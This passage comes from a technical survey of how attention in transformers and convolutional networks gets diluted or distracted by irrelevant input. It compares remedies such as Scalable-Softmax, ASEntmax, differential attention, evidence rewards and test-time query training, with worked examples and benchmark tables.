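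The comparison with ResNet-50 is less conclusive because, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out, a patch in the centre might do more harm to a convolutional network. Attention makes the attack possible, but training strongly affects how well it works. On larger images, ViT-B's accuracy under attack was 1.9%, while DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, had an accuracy of 39.8%. The attacker needed full access to the model, so these results describe a worst case.

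Attention can reduce the influence of a randomly corrupted region, but not of one designed to look relevant, because attention scores depend on what a region contains. Suppose 195 ordinary patches each score 0 for some query. A blank patch that scores −3 gets about 0.03% of the weight, so it has almost no effect. A patch designed to score 10 gets about 99%. In a convolutional network, a region can still produce extreme values, but it can't raise its own weight.

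### Attention modules in convolutional networks

Researchers also add attention to convolutional networks, usually as gates. A squeeze-and-excitation block computes one gate per channel, which is a map of where one learned feature appears in the image. It averages each channel over the image and passes the averages through a small network:

$$g = \text{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1\,\text{avg}(F))\big)$$

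Here $F$ contains the channels, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. The block then multiplies each channel by its gate. Another module, CBAM, adds a gate for each position in the image, so it can suppress a region as well as a feature. Unlike softmax weights, these gates don't have to add up to one, so the network can suppress every region if none is useful.

In *Learning to ignore*, Laakom, Chumachenko and colleagues (2021) argue that irrelevant features, such as image borders and common background textures, are easier to learn than relevant ones. They therefore train the module to identify what to ignore, then invert the result to get the gates. They measured only accuracy on ordinary test images, not robustness to occlusion, corruption or misleading backgrounds.

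On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, ResNet-50's error was 34.1% without attention, 32.8% with ordinary squeeze-and-excitation and 31.0% with the best inverted version. On ImageNet, the corresponding errors were 23.7%, 22.7% and 22.6%, so inverting the gates made almost no difference there.

The algebra also casts doubt on the explanation. The best inverted version on CIFAR-100 only puts a minus sign in front of $W_2$. With the usual random starting values, the network can learn the opposite sign just as easily, so this shouldn't change the results on average. Another version uses one minus the original gate, which is equivalent because $1 - \text{sigmoid}(z) = \text{sigmoid}(-z)$. Yet Laakom and colleagues report an error of 32.5% for that version, 1.5 points higher than for the first. They trained each version only three times, so much of the apparent benefit of learning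 to ignore could be due to chance or a difference in implementation.

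## Which changes to transformer attention or training reduce distraction?

Several changes to attention or training make transformers less distractible, but each helps mainly with one kind of failure. Sharper or sparser attention can stay focused when inputs are much longer than those in training. Rewarding a language model for finding the evidence makes it more accurate when the distractors are of a familiar kind. There is little evidence that any remedy works on new kinds of distractor.

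### Temperatures that adapt to the input

A lower temperature counters dilution by widening every gap between attention scores, but the model has to learn to use it. Lowering the temperature of an already trained Llama model made it less accurate on long documents. *Learning to Focus* (2025) instead makes a lower temperature part of the model's design and reports gains on long-context tasks, including answering questions from retrieved documents.

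Veličković and colleagues adjust the temperature to each input. They first compute the entropy of the attention weights, $H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, which is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. The temperature is then

$$\theta \approx \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

unless this would raise it above 1. They fitted the formula to inputs where the correct item did not have the highest score, using the temperature that gave the correct item the highest probability. Always selecting the top-scoring item would fail on such inputs.

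Without retraining, the method modestly improved accuracy on the task of finding the highest-priority item. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.1% on sets of 256 items, from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024, and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The formula gives a temperature of 0.44 at an entropy of 3, but a temperature above 1 at an entropy of 6, which is roughly an even spread over 400 tokens. The method therefore leaves the weights unchanged when they are most diluted.

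Language models need to be trained to use adaptive temperature, because numbers often span several tokens and forcing attention onto one of them can be harmful. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature, the model beat the ordinary version on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. They still call the method ad hoc because it delays the dispersion of attention but doesn't prevent it.

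A simpler approach uses only the input's length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a learned number. If one relevant token has a margin of $m$ over about $n$ equal distractors, its weight becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + n^{1-sm}}$$

A token's weight now grows with length if $sm$ is above 1, where $m$ is the token's margin. At $s = 0.43$, a value the paper uses as an illustration, a token with a margin of 3 gets 79% of the weight among 100 distractors and 94% among 10,000. The weight of a token with a margin of 2 still falls, from 34% to 22%.

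The same scaling also magnifies mistakes in the scores. A distractor that scores 1 higher than the relevant token gets 7 times as much weight as that token in an input of 100 tokens, and 52 times as much in an input of 10,000. Hayase and Karakida show that no single scaling law suits every arrangement of scores.

Scalable-Softmax seems to help in practice. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that it improved performance on long inputs with almost every position encoding tested. Models did best when trained with it from the start, but adding it to a pretrained model also helped somewhat.

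### Attention with exact zeros

Some alternatives to softmax can give distractors no weight at all. One family, called entmax, computes

$$\alpha_i = \left[(a-1)s_i - \tau\right]_+^{1/(a-1)}$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one. The parameter $a$ controls sparsity, and softmax is the limit as $a$ approaches 1.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use $a = 1.5$. At this value, a token that scores at least 2 higher than every distractor gets all the attention weight, however many distractors there are. If it scores only 1 higher than 10,000 equally scored distractors, it gets about 26% of the weight, compared with 0.03% under softmax.

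The drawback is that a relevant token can get zero weight. At $a = 1.5$, this happens whenever its score is at least 2 below the highest one. A small change in its score then has no effect on the output, so that example provides no gradient to raise the score.

Longer inputs make this worse because the range of scores tends to widen as tokens are added, so a fixed rule may discard too much. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore propose ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta(\ln n)^\gamma$ before applying entmax. Each head learns how $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the attending token. A negative $\gamma$ makes attention less sparse on longer inputs.

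They trained small transformers on inputs of 64 tokens to look up the values that belong to given keys. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on longer inputs:

| Attention | 256 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0 | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.9 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| 32 highest-scoring tokens only | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
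| Entmax | 100.0 | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Ordinary entmax did worse than softmax at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, so giving some tokens exactly zero weight was not enough by itself. Keeping only the 32 highest-scoring tokens also prevents dilution, but it failed almost as soon as inputs grew longer than those in training. This may be because 32 tokens were half of a 64-token training input but only an eighth of a 256-token input. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that some models that select tokens this way first combine the scores of several heads using softmax, and that this step can also suffer from dispersion.

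ASEntmax did worse than Scalable-Softmax at copying sequences 64 times longer than those in training, scoring 86.6% against 95.8%, and was close to softmax's 85.5%. Every method failed to sort sequences eight times the training length. *TabICLv2* (2026) also notes that alternatives to softmax need specialised software and can't use standard fast implementations such as FlashAttention.

### Weights that need not add up to one

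A model can add a constant to the softmax denominator so it doesn't need to use a token as an attention sink when nothing is relevant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned constant.

Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed gated attention, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged and shrinks the output instead. As Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, the output is

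$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) \cdot \text{sigmoid}(W_g X)$$

where $X$ contains the token vectors and $W_g$ is learned. A gate close to zero switches off a head that has found nothing useful. But if the head has mixed 15% evidence with 85% distractors, the gate shrinks both together, which is also the weakness of gating after attention on graphs.

Bae and colleagues propose changing the weights themselves:

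$$\alpha_i' = c\,\alpha_i + \frac{\bar{c} - c}{N}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the softmax weight, $c$ is a factor between zero and one computed from the input, $\bar{c}$ is its running average, and $N$ is the number of tokens.

If a token can attend to all $N$ tokens, lowering $c$ doesn't reduce the head's total attention, because the new weights always add up to $\bar{c}$. With $\bar{c} = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, softmax distributes only 0.1 of the 0.5 total, and the other 0.4 is spread evenly over all tokens, including distractors. A low $c$ therefore moves the head towards plain averaging. A high $c$ is more promising for filtering, because the second term becomes negative and subtracts a little weight from every token.

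Gated attention and affine-scaled attention both slightly improved ordinary benchmark scores. Bae and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over six tests of reasoning and knowledge. Standard attention scored 60.8%, gated attention 61.6%, affine-scaled attention 62.4% and the combination 63.1%. The gates added 264 million parameters and affine scaling only 2 million. None of these tests added distractors, so the gains provide little evidence about robustness.

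A learned sink does not eliminate distraction. In *Lost in the Noise*, gpt-oss-120b, which has a learned sink, lost 30% of its average score when hard negatives were present. That was the smallest relative loss among the seven models, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the sink.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention computes two sets of softmax weights, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and outputs

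$$(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$$

where $\lambda$ is usually learned, starting from 0.8. The idea is that both sets contain similar background noise, which the subtraction cancels. Ye and colleagues introduced the method in the Differential Transformer. According to Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, it reduced unsupported statements in summaries and answers to questions, probably by directing more attention to relevant text.

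For example, suppose a relevant token has a margin of 5 over 1,000 equal distractors in the first set and no margin in the second. Ordinary attention gives it 13% of the weight. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the net weights add up to 0.2, and the relevant token has 0.128 of that, or 64%.

The benefit shrinks as the number of distractors grows. With 10,000 distractors, the relevant token has only 7% of the net weight, compared with 1.5% under ordinary attention. Veličković and colleagues suspected this problem because both sets of weights may already be diluted before the subtraction. In *SEMA*, Tran, Xue and colleagues (2026) prove that each net weight still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the scores are bounded. They note that restricting attention to a fixed window would avoid this, but the model would then miss evidence outside the window.

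Subtraction can also amplify the effect of small changes to the input. At $\lambda = 0.8$, if a change shifts both sets of weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, the result changes 1.8 times as much as either set. If the shifts are in the same direction, they mostly cancel, and the result changes only 0.2 times as much. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite shifts because they help the subtraction separate relevant regions from noise.

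In tests on small vision transformers, adversarial attacks succeeded more often against differential attention than against standard attention when the model had a single attention layer. On a set of small photographs, an attack that changed each colour value by at most 1/255 succeeded 41% of the time when $\lambda$ started at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95, so a larger $\lambda$ doesn't always make the model more fragile.

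In deeper networks, however, differential attention was more robust than standard attention to these very small changes, though stronger attacks defeated both. In pretrained image models, differential attention was consistently more vulnerable on one dataset, but the differences were small on ImageNet. These results are good evidence of a weakness in shallow image models, but they don't show how language models with differential attention handle misleading text.

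### Training with distractors

Changing the attention formula doesn't help much if the model selects the wrong text. *Lost in the Noise* therefore tests training on questions paired with random documents, random chats or hard negatives. Some examples also include a useful hint.

The study compares two ways of using this data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. The model earns a further reward, called RARE, when it copies or paraphrases the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. A second language model checks that part against the known evidence.

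The table shows average scores (harmonic means) on the 11 tasks with hard negatives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Rewards for answers and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

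Rewarding evidence worked best for all three models, but only by about 2 points over rewarding correct answers. The largest model gained less than 3 points in total. The study reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in its table is 44.6, not 55.5.

Some of the improvement probably comes from better general ability, because training also raised scores on clean inputs. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's score on competition maths rose from 14.4 to 25.5, but the two tasks that require combining evidence from several documents, where hard negatives had badly hurt other models, improved by only 3 points each.

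Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting earlier abilities. But training on distractors can still help. The AliceAI model's developers greatly reduced its losses from irrelevant documents by including such documents in training. The result seems to depend on how the training is done and what else it includes.

Rewards for evidence, like supervised attention on graphs, require someone to identify the relevant part of the input in advance. But RARE rewards what the model writes and doesn't train its attention weights directly.

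### Removing irrelevant text before answering

Filtering out distractors before they reach the model means attention doesn't have to ignore them, but the filter has to solve much of the same problem. *Lost in the Noise* tested three methods in which language models refine the prompt, keep notes in an external memory or organise the context into a playbook. None helped much; they often removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required.

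A filter can lose the evidence more often and still be worthwhile when the distractors are harder. Llama-3.1-8B answered 62% of questions correctly in a long input full of hard distractors and 89% in a short input without them. If the model could never answer correctly without the evidence, a filter that produced the short input would have to keep the evidence at least 70% of the time to be worthwhile. For a long input of random passages, where the model scored 82.5%, the filter would have to keep the evidence at least 93% of the time.

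### Training on the input itself

Bansal and colleagues, who proved the score-dilution lemma, propose adapting the model to each long input before it answers. The method changes only the matrices that produce the queries:

1. Process the whole input once and store every token's key and value.
2. Choose a short span of the input at random and measure how well the model predicts each next token in it.
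3. Adjust the query matrices to reduce the prediction error, leaving everything else fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then answer the question.

Keeping the keys and values fixed avoids reprocessing the full input after each step. The standard setting uses 32 steps on spans of 128 tokens, which takes about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

The researchers prove that a small enough step can increase the relevant token's margin. If $k_*$ is its key, a step that reduces $-\ln \alpha_*$ moves the query in the direction

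$$k_* - \sum_j \alpha_j k_j$$

which is towards the relevant key and away from the average of all the keys, weighted by attention. But this proof assumes that training already knows which token is relevant. The actual method only predicts random parts of the input, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will increase the right margin.

Measurements suggest that it often does. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to find an error in a bank's transaction log or a bug in a code repository. They compared the method with ordinary reasoning before answering:

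| Task and length | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, query training | Attention on evidence, reasoning | Attention on evidence, query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log, 512 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Bank log, 9,560 tokens | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Code, 512 tokens | 50.0% | 45.7% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Code, 10,000 tokens | 10.0% | 20.2% | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Query training did worse on short inputs and better on long ones, as expected if it mainly counters dilution. It kept much more attention on the evidence in the long bank log, but accuracy was still only 8.4%.

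On LongBench-v2, a collection of long-document tasks, Qwen3-4B averaged 27.0% when it answered directly, 33.5% with reasoning and 39.6% with query training. The reported gain of 12.6 points is over direct answers, and the gain over reasoning is 6.1 points. Query training worked about equally well over a tenfold range of learning rates and did much worse only at extreme ones. In the longest code test, accuracy stayed between 17.8% and 20.2% within that range but was 1.0% at ten times the range's highest rate.

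### More distractors and new kinds of distractor

Remedies for dilution have the best evidence on longer inputs, while the training methods have hardly faced that test:

| Remedy | More distractors than in training | New kinds of distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive temperature | Small gains | No direct test |
| Scalable-Softmax | Clear gains, but accuracy still falls | No direct test |
| ASEntmax | Large gains on some tasks | No direct test |
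| Gated and affine-scaled attention | No test | No test |
| Differential attention | Dilution remains in theory | More fragile under attack in shallow image models |
| Rewards for evidence | No direct test | New examples of familiar kinds |
| Query training | Better than reasoning on long inputs | Gains on varied documents, without controlled distractors |

*Lost in the Noise* took its training and test data from different sources and checked for overlap. But both sets contained the same three kinds of distractor, and the same procedure generated the hard negatives in each. A model could therefore have learned to recognize those distractors without learning to judge relevance in general. Query training avoids part of this problem because it adapts to the distractors in the actual input, although its objective doesn't label them as irrelevant.

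Even the best results on longer inputs depend on the task. Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a hidden item from longer texts. At about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the simplest version of the task was 11.4% with softmax, 92.0% with Scalable-Softmax and 99.8% with ASEntmax. On a harder version at the same length, accuracy was 0.0%, 14.8% and 25.4%, although all three models had scored at least 99% on both versions at the training length.
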